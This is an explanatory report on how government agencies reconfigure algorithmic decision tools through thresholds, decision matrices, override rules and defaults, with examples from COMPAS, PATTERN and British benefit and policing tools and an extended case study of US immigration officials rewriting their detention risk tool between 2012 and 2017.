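# How government agencies change the settings of algorithmic decision tools, and what this implies for safeguards on general-purpose AI

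## The settings of a decision tool and who controls them

Government agencies use software to help them decide how to treat people. Police forces use it to pick out faces in a crowd, courts to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, prisons to sort inmates by risk, and benefit offices to choose which claims to investigate. Such a decision tool scores a person or a case, then either recommends an action to an official or takes the action itself. The organisation that builds the tool is its developer, and the one that uses it, usually a government agency, is its deployer.

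Most tools are built around a statistical model that produces only a score. Separate settings determine whether that score leads to a police stop or a withheld payment, and the agency using the tool can usually change them without retraining or replacing the model. This becomes a problem when the agency has defended the tool by citing one of those settings, such as a cautious cut-off or a promise that an official looks at every case. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that governments now buy, raise a similar problem because some of the limits that developers place on them are also settings.

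### From a record to an action

The table follows one invented claim for housing support through a typical tool.

| Step | The invented claim | What can change while the model stays the same | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input data | Income, household size, recent changes of address | Which records feed the tool and how often they refresh | Deployer, within what the software accepts |
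| Score | 78 out of 100 | The group against which the software ranks the score | Developer, sometimes with options for the deployer |
| Threshold: the score at which the output changes | 70, so the tool flags the claim | The number | Deployer |
| Risk level | "High" | How many levels exist and where they begin | Deployer |
| Decision matrix: the table that turns risk levels into a recommended action | High risk and a large monthly payment lead to a full review | Any cell of the table | Deployer's policy staff or a local committee |
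| Recommendation | "Review before next payment" | The wording and the list of possible actions | Deployer |
| Human review | A caseworker has 20 minutes and may depart from the recommendation (an override) | Time, training, and whether an override needs a supervisor's consent | Deployer's managers |
| Default: what happens if no official intervenes | Payment continues | Payment could stop instead | Deployer, sometimes bound by law |

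In practice, developers and deployers share control over some settings. One example is COMPAS, a risk assessment for US prisons, jails and probation offices, developed by Northpointe. *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), Northpointe's set of answers for prospective customers, explains that the software ranks each person's raw score against a "norm group" and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Each agency decides, with Northpointe's guidance, whether to compare people with prisoners, jail inmates, people on probation or a mixture. An agency could therefore move someone up or down the scale by switching groups, even if that person's answers stayed the same.

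Northpointe also lets agencies set their own cut-offs to match local tolerance of risk. It suggests that a rural community might lower the cut-off for violence to 7, while a city might keep it at 8 or consider 9. If the cut-off is the lowest decile counted as high risk, the high-risk band covers the top 40% of the norm group at 7 and the top 20% at 9.

The consequence of each risk level is a separate choice, and a low score does not always help the person scored. *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) describes a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used until recently to sort arrested people into high, moderate and low risk of offending. Only people rated moderate risk could enter a rehabilitation scheme that spared them prosecution and a criminal record if they kept to a four-month contract. Moving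 either boundary of the moderate band would have changed who was eligible.

Decision matrices leave even more to local officials. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use before trial, gives a defendant one score for the likelihood of missing court and another for the likelihood of a new arrest. It makes no recommendation by itself. APPR, a project that supports courts using the PSA, says in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that a team of local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others should decide what goes in each box of the matrix. The team has to do this before it knows how often local people with each score appear in court and avoid arrest, so APPR advises using figures from elsewhere and revising the matrix once local results come in. Many places also add rules for serious charges, because a person with no record who is charged with grave violence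 can score very low. The City of New Orleans uses a violence flag that raises the defendant by one risk level. Two people with identical scores can therefore be released under quite different conditions in different cities.

Whether a tool gives a recommendation at all is also a setting. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied US judges who had long received risk predictions without advice. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright found that the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by 50% in marginal cases. An agency can also limit what a tool can recommend, as US immigration officials did when they removed "release" from their detention tool's recommendations.

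Disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use a program that leads them screen by screen to a standard written explanation. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert 2026) describes how the agency changed the program, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on one particular rule. The agency may well have been preventing a mistake, but Talbert, a data scientist, points out that a court reviewing such a file sees only the reasoning the software allowed.

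### Two thresholds for the same 1,000 claims

The threshold is the easiest of these settings to change and the easiest to mistake for a technical detail. In this invented example, a benefit office receives 1,000 claims, 50 fraudulent and 950 honest, and is choosing between two thresholds for its one model.

| | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 45 | 25 |
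| Fraudulent claims missed | 5 | 25 |
| Honest claims flagged | 190 | 19 |
| All claims flagged | 235 | 44 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 19% | 57% |

A false positive is an honest claim that the tool flags. With the threshold set at 70, the office catches nine in ten frauds, but four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the office raises the threshold to 90, it flags very few honest claimants but misses half the fraud.

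Overall accuracy is not enough to decide between the two thresholds. The tool sorts 805 claims correctly at a threshold of 70 and 956 at 90, but a tool that flagged nobody would sort 950 correctly and be useless to a benefit office.

The office can calculate that lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 20 more frauds and flags 171 more honest people, or about 8.6 for each extra fraud. The lower threshold makes sense only if missing one fraud does more harm than flagging 8.6 honest people, which depends on what a flag leads to. A threshold of 70 may be reasonable if a flag leads to a short phone call, but probably not if it stops someone's rent money. The model can't inform that judgement, and an office that keeps the default threshold is accepting the judgement of whoever set it.

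Yeung and Harkens make the same point with a skin-cancer test for home use. Its designer should accept many false alarms, because a false alarm only leads to a doctor's visit while a missed cancer may be fatal. Criminal law makes the opposite trade-off by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some guilty people go so that fewer innocent people are convicted. They conclude that criminal justice tools must distribute errors in line with the presumption of innocence, which makes the cut-off a legal question as well as a statistical one.

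Scholars agree less on how formally an agency should make such choices. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that when a system's design settles policy, agencies should stop treating the design as procurement and use procedures that allow for expert reasoning and public participation. Talbert would require public notice in fewer cases and exempt threshold adjustments that do not materially affect outcomes. The exemption is sensible for small corrections, but it would not cover the benefit office's choice between thresholds of 70 and 90, which changes the number of people flagged more than fivefold.

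British police guidance lets a senior officer choose the threshold for live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) calls for a threshold that keeps false alerts to a level the officer finds acceptable, and suggests no more than one per 1,000 people scanned in most situations. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* explains that the force paused deployments after a University of Cambridge study found that the software identified Black men more reliably than other groups. The force then took advice on a second study and settled on a threshold of 55. Its scientific adviser thought the threshold could go down to 51, but that a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in the proportion of false alerts.

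This is the same kind of trade-off as in the invented example, and an outsider can dispute it, but would first want to know what the 0.23% is a share of. If it is a share of everyone scanned, a crowd of 10,000 would produce 23 extra false alerts, more than double the national ceiling. If it is a share of existing alarms, the increase would be trivial.

Some agencies decide how many cases to review, and that number determines the score threshold. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends councils a monthly list of housing benefit claims ranked by risk, and under its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020) it singles out the 400,000 highest-scoring cases nationally. The DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* says that councils should consider working down the list if they have money to review more cases than the high-risk ones they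 find. The effective threshold therefore depends on budgets and other claimants' scores, so a claimant can end up above or below it even if their own score hasn't changed.

### Overrides, defaults and the people who never get a review

Agencies commonly answer worries about false positives by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Developers expect officials to disagree with their tools in some cases, and Northpointe gives 8% to 15% as a normal range for overrides. A much higher rate is ambiguous. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, reads it as a sign that practitioners do not accept the matrix, and advises agencies to rebuild agreement or review the matrix. APPR wants exceptions limited to a few types of case so that they do not become the norm. Both positions are reasonable, but together they mean that a manager who tightens the override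 rules may be restoring consistency or disabling a safeguard, and the written instruction could look the same in either case. Officials also differ in how they use their discretion. The judges in Albright's study varied in how closely they followed recommendations, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score.

The default determines what happens to cases that no official reviews. Suppose the invented office's staff can review 100 flagged claims before the next payment date. With a threshold of 90, they can review all 44. With a threshold of 70, 235 claims are flagged and 135 go unreviewed. If staff pick cases at random, about 109 of those 135 belong to honest claimants. These claimants notice nothing if the default is "continue payment", but if it is "stop payment", they lose their money without anyone having looked at their cases. The office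 could cause this by lowering the threshold without hiring more staff, even if its policy on human review stayed the same.

### When a changed setting counts as reconfiguration

A stated safeguard is a protection that an agency or developer has said, publicly or in a formal document, that the tool provides. Reconfiguration is a change to the tool's settings or rules of use after that statement, without replacement of the tool. The cases of most concern meet four conditions:

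1. There was a stated safeguard.
2. A setting or rule of use changed.
3. The change weakened the safeguard.
4. Nobody told the public at the time.

A US prison tool shows how the test works and where it is hard to apply. The Justice Department created PATTERN under the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, to score prisoners on their risk of reoffending and sort them into minimum, low, medium and high risk. The law required the department to publish the method, and in July 2019 it published a chart of the cut-offs. A man with a violence score of 21 or less counted as minimum risk. In spring 2020, the attorney general told prisons to give minimum-risk inmates priority for home confinement because of Covid-19. An inmate named Blayne Davis had a score of 7 and expected to qualify. As ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* recounts, prison staff handed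 Davis a different chart, from an unpublished draft policy, that lowered the limit to 6.

The first two conditions hold because the published chart let prisoners check their own category and the Bureau of Prisons then changed the categories. The fourth also holds, since a spokesman confirmed to ProPublica that the bureau had made the change without informing the public. The stricter figure also appears in a table on the bureau's website, *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies such tools, told ProPublica, "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument."

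The third condition is harder to establish than the drop from 21 to 6 suggests, because the scoring changed as well. In January 2020, the Department of Justice announced in *The First Step Act of 2018* that it had dropped two factors, including age at first arrest, and added credit for time without disciplinary offences. A score of 7 may therefore not represent the same risk on both scales. To learn how many men lost minimum-risk status because of the cut-off alone, someone would have to score the same prisoners under both versions.

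PATTERN also had errors that were there from the start and did not come from anyone weakening a setting. In January 2021 outside experts reported discrepancies in some of its measures, and the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* (2022) describes the coding and specification errors that they and the bureau's researchers then corrected. According to Connecticut Public (2022), mistakes in the tool had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category. The remedy was a better model, which came with new cut-offs. The Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* lowers the ceiling for minimum general risk among men from 10 to 5 and raises the ceiling for low risk from 30 to 39, but the bureau put these numbers where prisoners and their lawyers could find them.

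Using a tool for a new purpose is a separate problem. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* objected that PATTERN was not meant for decisions about home confinement in a health emergency. That objection would apply even if no cut-off had changed since 2019. In 2020, a prisoner in Davis's position faced a secret cut-off, a model with coding errors and a use its designers had not intended, all at the same time.

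Several well-documented cases meet only three of the four conditions. When an agency announces that it is lowering a threshold, the fourth condition fails because the change is public, and the public response suggests what secrecy prevents in other cases. When a customer never adopts the threshold that a developer recommends, the second condition fails because no setting has changed. But the people the tool scores are no better protected than if the setting had been changed, and the developer may still be citing the recommendation as a safeguard.

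## How US immigration officials rewrote their detention tool, 2012 to 2017

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had already made two major rewrites to its detention tool before it removed the "release" option in 2017. ICE, the agency within the US Department of Homeland Security that arrests, detains and deports migrants, runs the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, on almost every adult it takes into custody. The tool scores how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond, then recommends whether to hold them while their deportation case proceeds. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that from January 2013 the tool guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Evans, a law professor, and Koulish, a political scientist, sued to obtain the scoring rules, so one person's points can be compared across versions.

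### What officials promised

Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment. The Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to ensure that people attend their hearings and do not endanger anyone. In a 2009 review for ICE, Dora Schriro recommended a risk assessment that would identify dangerous people and let the agency supervise more of the others in the community. Koulish points out in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that similar tools had reduced pretrial detention in the criminal courts.

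ICE's director, John Morton, told Congress that the tool would improve transparency and uniformity. Officials told the UN refugee agency that ICE would screen for vulnerable people, such as the seriously ill, and would not detain them unless a statute required it. These assurances and the promise to base detention on flight risk and danger were the tool's stated safeguards.

The Obama administration expected resistance from ICE staff. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) describe the design as a "nudge" because officers could reject a recommendation but had to record why, which made a harsh decision slightly more work than a lenient one. ICE described the tool differently to its staff, telling them in a 2012 list of frequently asked questions that it existed to support the agency's enforcement priorities and did not replace local policy on bond.

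### The first version

An ICE officer first asks about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy and sole care of a child. The software checks whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain criminal convictions. It then calculates the two scores.

The danger score, which ICE calls risk to public safety, comes mostly from criminal records. In the first version, the offence that led to the arrest added 2 points if ICE rated its severity low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest. The worst of the person's other convictions added points according to its severity and age. A low-severity conviction, for example, added 2 points in its first five years, 1 in the next five and none after that. Further convictions, open warrants for violent crimes, past escapes and suspected gang membership also added points.

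ICE made an exception for drunk driving and domestic violence. A charge for either added 7 points, as many as intentional homicide, even without a conviction. Evans and Koulish treat this as evidence that ICE was scoring its enforcement preferences from the start, because the software dropped the extra points when calculating how secure a facility the person needed. But the two decisions could justify different scores, because a drunk driver may be dangerous on the road but not in a locked building. ICE has not shown where either number came from, however. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the tool's factors and weights and received nothing that explained them.

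A final removal order with no appeal pending added 5 points to the flight score, and having no stable address added 2. Ties to the area subtracted points: 2 for a US citizen spouse or child, and 1 each for living with close family, keeping the same address for six months, and having a lawyer. The tool rated people as low flight risks only if they scored -5 or below. In Koulish's sample of 592 assessments from ICE's Baltimore office in spring 2013, it rated 4.9% of people as low flight risks and 59.1% as high.

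The table gives the thresholds for both scores in each version.

| Level | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low danger | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Medium danger | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| High danger | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Low flight risk | -5 or below | -2 or below | 1 or below |
| Medium flight risk | -4 to 1 | -1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| High flight risk | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

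A decision matrix turned the two levels into one of four outcomes. "Release" meant release under supervision, and "bond" meant detention unless the person paid a set sum. "Detain" meant detention without bond, which left the person to seek release from an immigration judge. "Supervisor" meant that the tool made no recommendation. Separate rules covered people with special vulnerabilities or final removal orders, and people whom the law required ICE to hold. For everyone else, the matrix changed as follows.

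| Danger | Flight risk | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
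| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

The software suggested a bond of $1,000 for each point of the two scores combined. Someone with a danger score of 12 and a flight score of 2 would have a suggested bond of $14,000. If the flight score were -5 instead, the suggestion would be $7,000.

A supervisor then made the final decision. The review screen showed the risk levels and the recommendation, and the supervisor could choose to open the individual factors. Supervisors who departed from a recommendation had to justify it in writing. When the outcome was "supervisor", the tool made no recommendation, so the supervisor could detain or release without giving a reason. Moving a group of people from "release" to "supervisor" therefore removed a check on detaining them, even though the same official still made the decision.

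A hypothetical migrant has two traffic offences from the past five years, one of which led to the arrest by ICE. The migrant has a lawyer and has lived for more than six months at one address with close family, including a child who is a US citizen. No other factor in the tool's first version applies. Each offence adds 2 points, for a danger score of 4. Living with family, the stable address and the lawyer each subtract 1 point, and the child subtracts 2, for a flight score of -5. Both scores are just inside the low band, so the tool recommends release. Without the lawyer, the flight score would be -4 and the supervisor would decide.

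This migrant also crossed the border without authorisation after 1 January 2014. The first version's rules did not score the date of entry and would have given the answer "release". This result is hypothetical because ICE had replaced that version before it could have assessed such a person.

### January 2014: matching the tool to its supervisors

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations, well above the range that Northpointe considers normal for COMPAS. Some supervisors were correcting an error in the tool, and others were following local policy.

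The most common reason for an override was expedited removal, a procedure that lets officers order a deportation without a judge. The law requires detention in these cases, but the tool recommended bond, so supervisors kept correcting it. ICE fixed the rule later in 2013. The next most common reason was drunk driving. Supervisors changed "bond" to "detain" in roughly 30% of cases with a drunk driving charge or conviction. Some field offices automatically detained these people, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The tool was supposed to reduce this kind of local variation, but its designers responded by making sure that it scored drunk driving in line with current ICE policy.

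In January 2014, ICE headquarters rewrote the tool's scoring. It told field offices that the changes would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to the decisions staff were already making, and that supervisors would need to override it less often. The new version lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3 and the minimum score for high danger from 12 to 9. It also raised domestic violence and most drug possession from low to moderate severity. A single conviction in the past five years for possessing a drug other than marijuana now ruled out a release recommendation.

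Other changes made the tool more lenient. ICE reduced petty larceny and illegal re-entry from moderate to low severity and cut the points for gang membership from 7 to 5. It gave more weight to several community ties and made a low flight-risk rating easier to get. For someone with no criminal record who had lived with close family at one address for six months, the flight-risk score fell from -2 to -6, and the tool recommended release instead of leaving the decision to a supervisor. The tool also stopped recommending detention for people who had returned after deportation if they had a special vulnerability and were not rated highly dangerous, and left their cases to a supervisor instead.

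The invented migrant did worse. Living with family, having a settled address and having a citizen child now subtracted 3 points each, which brought the flight score down to -10. The danger score was still 4, but 4 now counted as medium, and the matrix did not recommend release for anyone of medium danger, however strong their ties. That left the decision to the supervisor, who under the 2012 rules would have had to explain a choice to detain this person but no longer did.

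A danger score one point lower would have changed that outcome. If neither traffic offence had led to the arrest, one conviction would have scored 2 points and the other 1. The danger score would have been 3, and the tool would still have recommended release.

Evans and Koulish mainly object to the evidence ICE relied on. The released documents show that ICE changed the scores because supervisors were detaining people with criminal records, but not that anyone had checked whether people rated low danger committed crimes after release. An override rate of 25% was a good reason to re-examine the matrix, but ICE could not tell from it whether the tool or the supervisors had assessed the danger correctly.

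It was also unclear whether officers would keep disagreeing with the tool. Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million assessments made under 19 versions of the algorithm, many of them nearly identical, and tracked how often the officers who completed the assessments objected to the recommendation. The rate fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the November 2012 election, while the rules stayed the same. Officers may have been getting used to the tool. ICE could have waited to see how far the rate would fall, and used the time to find out what happened to the people it released.

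### February 2015: fourteen points for a date

In November 2014 President Obama announced new enforcement priorities, which he summed up as "felons, not families". The priorities included people who had entered unlawfully after 1 January 2014, and in February 2015 ICE rewrote the tool to match. Unauthorised entry after that date now added 14 points to the flight-risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. Visa abuse added 7 points.

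ICE also dropped most of the factors that earlier versions had used to judge whether someone would abscond. Having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application no longer lowered the score, and a history of absconding no longer raised it. Someone who entered in 2010 and fled after receiving a final removal order in 2012 would have scored 7 points under the 2014 rules, before counting home and family ties: 5 for the order and 2 for fleeing. Under the 2015 rules, the same person would have scored 1 point, for an old order that ICE had never carried out, and gone from a high flight risk to a low one. Anyone trying to predict flight would probably not have made that change.

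ICE made the new danger score more lenient on most traffic offences by putting them in a new "lowest" severity level worth no points. Evans and Koulish welcome this, because many states do not issue driving licences to residents without immigration papers, so a conviction for driving without a licence is poor evidence of danger. But ICE also added weapons offences and drug distribution to the offences worth 7 points. It raised suspected gang membership to 9 points, enough on its own for a high danger rating and a recommendation of detention without bond. An officer could record gang membership on the word of an untested informant. In its training manual, ICE told officers to count as a gang member a man who had been close to a gang in his teens and had since distanced himself from it.

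The new matrix never recommended bond. It recommended detention without bond in five of its nine cells, up from two. ICE did add one restriction on supervisors, who needed the field office director's approval to detain someone solely for abusing a visa.

The invented migrant's points under the three versions were as follows.

| Factor | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
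| Traffic offence that led to the arrest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other traffic offence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Danger score** | **4 (low)** | **4 (medium)** | **0 (low)** |
| Lives with close family | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Same address for six months | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| US citizen child | -2 | -3 | -1 |
| Lawyer | -1 | -1 | Not scored |
| Unauthorised entry after 1 January 2014 | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| **Flight score** | **-5 (low)** | **-10 (low)** | **11 (high)** |
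| **Outcome** | **Release** | **Supervisor** | **Supervisor** |

Neither the 2014 nor the 2015 version recommends release, but the reasons differ. The 2014 result was due to the migrant's traffic offences, which no longer counted in 2015, when the entry date was the reason instead. If the migrant had crossed the border in December 2013, the flight score would have been -3 and the tool would have recommended release.

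A guide for ICE staff shows that the agency decided which groups the tool should recommend for release and set the points accordingly. The guide lists the administration's enforcement priorities beside the recommendation each should produce, and notes that everyone else will receive low scores and a recommendation of release.

The underlying policy can be defended. The administration had announced its priorities openly, every government must decide how to use limited detention space, and recent arrivals have had less time to form ties. But the earlier versions of the tool could already score weak ties directly, and Evans and Koulish cite court data showing that most newly arrived asylum seekers attend their first hearings.

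A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" on the review screen could also easily miss that the label stood for a date of entry. The policy was public, but how the tool converted it into flight points was not. Evans and Koulish conclude that the tool recommended unconstitutional detention for hundreds of thousands of people, because the Constitution allows civil detention only for actual flight risk or danger. They call their constitutional analysis preliminary, but the evidence that ICE stopped measuring flight risk does not depend on it.

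Officers still disagreed with the tool after the rewrites. Under the last version that Koulish and Calvo studied, they objected in fewer than 2% of cases that the tool rated high danger and in about a fifth of those it rated low. Their overall rate of objection rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the rules stayed the same. On 26 September, the union that represented ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump. Two days later, officers objected in 53.1% of low-danger cases, compared with an average of 26% over the surrounding six weeks. That spike is limited evidence because it was brief and involved only around a hundred cases a day. Still, the longer rise suggests that ICE had fitted its scores to preferences that could change as an election approached.

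### 2017: no more "release"

The Trump administration made a much simpler change by removing "release" from the tool's recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed this in a statement quoted in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. The department said it was following the president's executive order on border security, which called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting some migrants live outside detention while their cases proceed.

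According to Quartz's full headline, the tool now recommended detention "100% of the time", but the department's statement makes a weaker claim. Every earlier version could also leave the decision to a supervisor, and Evans and Koulish write that after the change, low-risk people relied on a supervisor to use discretion in their favour or waited weeks for an immigration judge.

The invented migrant had already lost the release recommendation. If the other rules stayed the same, the otherwise identical person who crossed in December 2013 now lost it too. That person's danger and flight scores would still both be low, but low scores no longer led to a recommendation of release.

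The 2014 and 2015 rewrites each tightened some rules and loosened others, so whether they weakened the safeguard depends on whose case you look at. The 2017 change only tightened rules. The executive order was public from the start, but the department did not confirm that it had altered the tool until the following year, in response to a journalist. Supervisors could still release people, and how they used that power was later the subject of a lawsuit in New York.

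### How much protection the first version gave

It is unclear whether the tool was ever much of a safeguard, because it rarely recommended release even before the major rewrites. Between July 2012 and December 2013, it did so in 1,558 of 228,095 cases, or nearly 0.7%. Koulish takes this count from the department's inspector general, who gives the share as 0.6%, apparently rounded down. ICE detained 91.4% of the people assessed. HSToday reported the inspector general's conclusion that the tool was "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

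The law explains part of this. Among Baltimore arrestees whose type of removal case Koulish could identify, 63% fell under mandatory detention, so no scoring system could have recommended releasing them without contradicting a statute. The tool's settings explain much of the rest. ICE had promoted the tool as a way to detain fewer people, but the 2012 matrix led to "release" only for people who scored low on both danger and flight risk, and only 1.7% of the Baltimore sample did.

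Most of the people ICE released had no release recommendation from the tool. If ICE detained 91.4% of those assessed, it released about 19,600 people, more than 12 times as many as the tool recommended releasing. Many of these releases probably came from the 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation. In Baltimore, supervisors released more than 40% of the people in such cases.

Koulish also reports that Baltimore supervisors overrode most of the tool's release recommendations, but the tool recommended release for only 0.8% of the sample, or about five people. It is more telling that the people ICE detained in Baltimore had much the same danger ratings as the people it released. One office's decisions over a few months cannot represent the whole country, and mandatory detention complicates the comparison. Still, if ICE had based its decisions mainly on danger, one would expect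 the people it detained to have higher danger ratings than the people it released.

ICE's instructions gave supervisors little reason to give the scores priority. In one training scenario, an officer recommends releasing a man with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney problems. The guide to the scenario says that similar cases need not end the same way and that each field office will influence the decision. Despite the promise of uniformity, a person's chance of release therefore still depended on where ICE arrested them.

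The screening for vulnerable people came closest to working. In early 2013, ICE released 27% of those it had identified as vulnerable, compared with 10% of everyone assessed. Some of that gap may be because vulnerable people tend to have shorter criminal records. But ICE still detained 63% of the vulnerable people whom the law allowed it to release, which broke a promise officials had made to the UN refugee agency and did not require changing any of the tool's settings.

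The first version included one modest protection, which required supervisors to justify detaining anyone the tool recommended releasing. The designers hoped this would discourage needless detention, but it applied to fewer than one case in a hundred, and the 2017 change reduced that to none. Supervisors still had to justify releasing anyone the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general later criticised such releases on this ground, in an audit of 266 from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years which found that staff had not adequately justified 190 of them, according to HSToday.

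### Six years to obtain the rules

Almost nobody outside ICE could have detected any of this at the time. Officers put a printed summary of each assessment in the migrant's file, but did not give a copy to the migrant, the migrant's lawyer or the immigration judge who reviewed the detention. A lawyer arguing that a client was unlikely to flee might not know that ICE had rated the client a high flight risk, or that the rating came from a date of entry.

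Secrecy also hid ordinary mistakes. Evans and Koulish found that the software treated violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed it as one. Because of this error, ICE would have wrongly told people that they had no right to a bond hearing. Evans and Koulish think the error may have affected thousands of people. An immigration lawyer with access to the rules could have spotted it by comparing them with the statute.

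Koulish and another researcher, Mark Noferi, began asking for records in 2011, while ICE was preparing to pilot the tool. They received printed results that showed the risk levels but not how the software had calculated them. In autumn 2014 a larger group that included Evans filed five requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The department replied that it had no records on how the tool scored risk or identified mandatory detention, even though the tool had been running nationwide for well over a year.

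The researchers appealed within the department and then, in February 2016, sued in federal court in Minnesota with the help of pro bono lawyers. They signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office, so that the incoming administration could not reopen the terms. They then had to challenge the department again over documents it had agreed to provide. Evans and Koulish have since put material in a public repository, including the business rules, the training course and a spreadsheet of the scoring values. The department provided the last documents, which revealed the full history of the algorithm, in May 2018, after the tool had stopped recommending release.

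## What the 2017 change did to releases, and the lawsuit that followed

ICE's detention tool last recommended releasing someone on 5 June 2017. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared ICE's decisions just before and just after that date to measure how much the new version of the software reduced people's chances of release. This method is called regression discontinuity in time.

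The method works because the people ICE assessed in late May probably resembled those it assessed in mid-June, and the same officers handled both groups under the same law and the same president. If officers had simply been getting stricter month by month, the release rate would have fallen gradually through that date. A sudden drop on the date suggests that something ICE did that day caused it.

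### Half as many releases

After the 2017 change, releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, counting both outright release and release on bond.

After the 2017 change, the tool no longer recommended release. It also referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often, and it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. It now recommended detention for many people whom the old version would have recommended for release or left to a supervisor. If officers were judging each case for themselves, they should have started rejecting the tool's recommendation much more often. Hausman found that they rejected it only slightly more often, and that when they chose release, their supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

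Before the 2017 change, ICE officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Judges who set bail depart from detention recommendations far more readily. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may defer more because they lack a judge's independence and answer to the agency's managers.

This pattern suggests that the cut in referrals mattered at least as much as the loss of the "release" recommendation. Officers already rejected most release recommendations, so removing that option could affect only the minority of cases in which they had accepted it. The new version also left far fewer cases without a recommendation, and such cases had probably led to many of the earlier releases. Hausman could not test this explanation because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and the study cannot separate the effects of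 the new scores and the new recommendations. The data also lacked demographic information, so Hausman could not tell whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

The method cannot separate the effect of the new software from the effect of any new instructions that ICE managers gave officers at the same time. This hardly affects Hausman's main conclusion that ICE decided to detain more people and carried out the decision through a software change the public could not see. But it makes the drop in releases a less reliable measure of how far a changed recommendation can shift officials' decisions without other pressure.

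### Officers in New York had already started

Evidence suggests that the policy changed before the software did. In January 2017 President Trump issued an executive order on immigration enforcement, and about three weeks later the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's criminal record or level of risk. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that supervisors in ICE's New York City office then began to override the tool more often. Among people it rated as low danger, they overrode its recommendation in about 15% of cases in February and almost 40% in May.

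The rate dropped quickly in June, when the new version arrived, because supervisors no longer had any release recommendations to reject. The drop doesn't mean that they had become more lenient.

Koulish and Evans conclude that the new version formalised what officers were already doing. ICE had adapted the tool to its staff before. Koulish and Calvo found that when officers had objected much more to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, the next scoring rules tended to be more punitive.

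The New York office's records allow an estimate of how much of the fall came before the software change. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) summarises them for a lawsuit against ICE. Hausman was a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) until 2019. The table uses his figures. Subtracting the earlier years from his totals up to 5 June 2017 gives separate results for the two parts of that year.

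| Period | Cases | Offered bond | Released | Rated low on both danger and flight risk | Released from that group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 5,159 | 1,112 (22%) | 960 (19%) | 151 | 62 (41%) |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 559 (14%) | 1,025 (26%) | 331 | 179 (54%) |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 45 (2%) | 116 (6%) | 124 | 29 (23%) |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 1 | 84 (6%) | 113 | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 1,003 | 2 | 42 (4%) | 155 | 31 (20%) |
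| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 1,966 | 2 | 29 (1%) | 89 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 1 | 45 (1%) | 163 | 5 (3%) |
| January to September 2019 | 1,647 | 1 | 35 (2%) | 70 | 2 (3%) |

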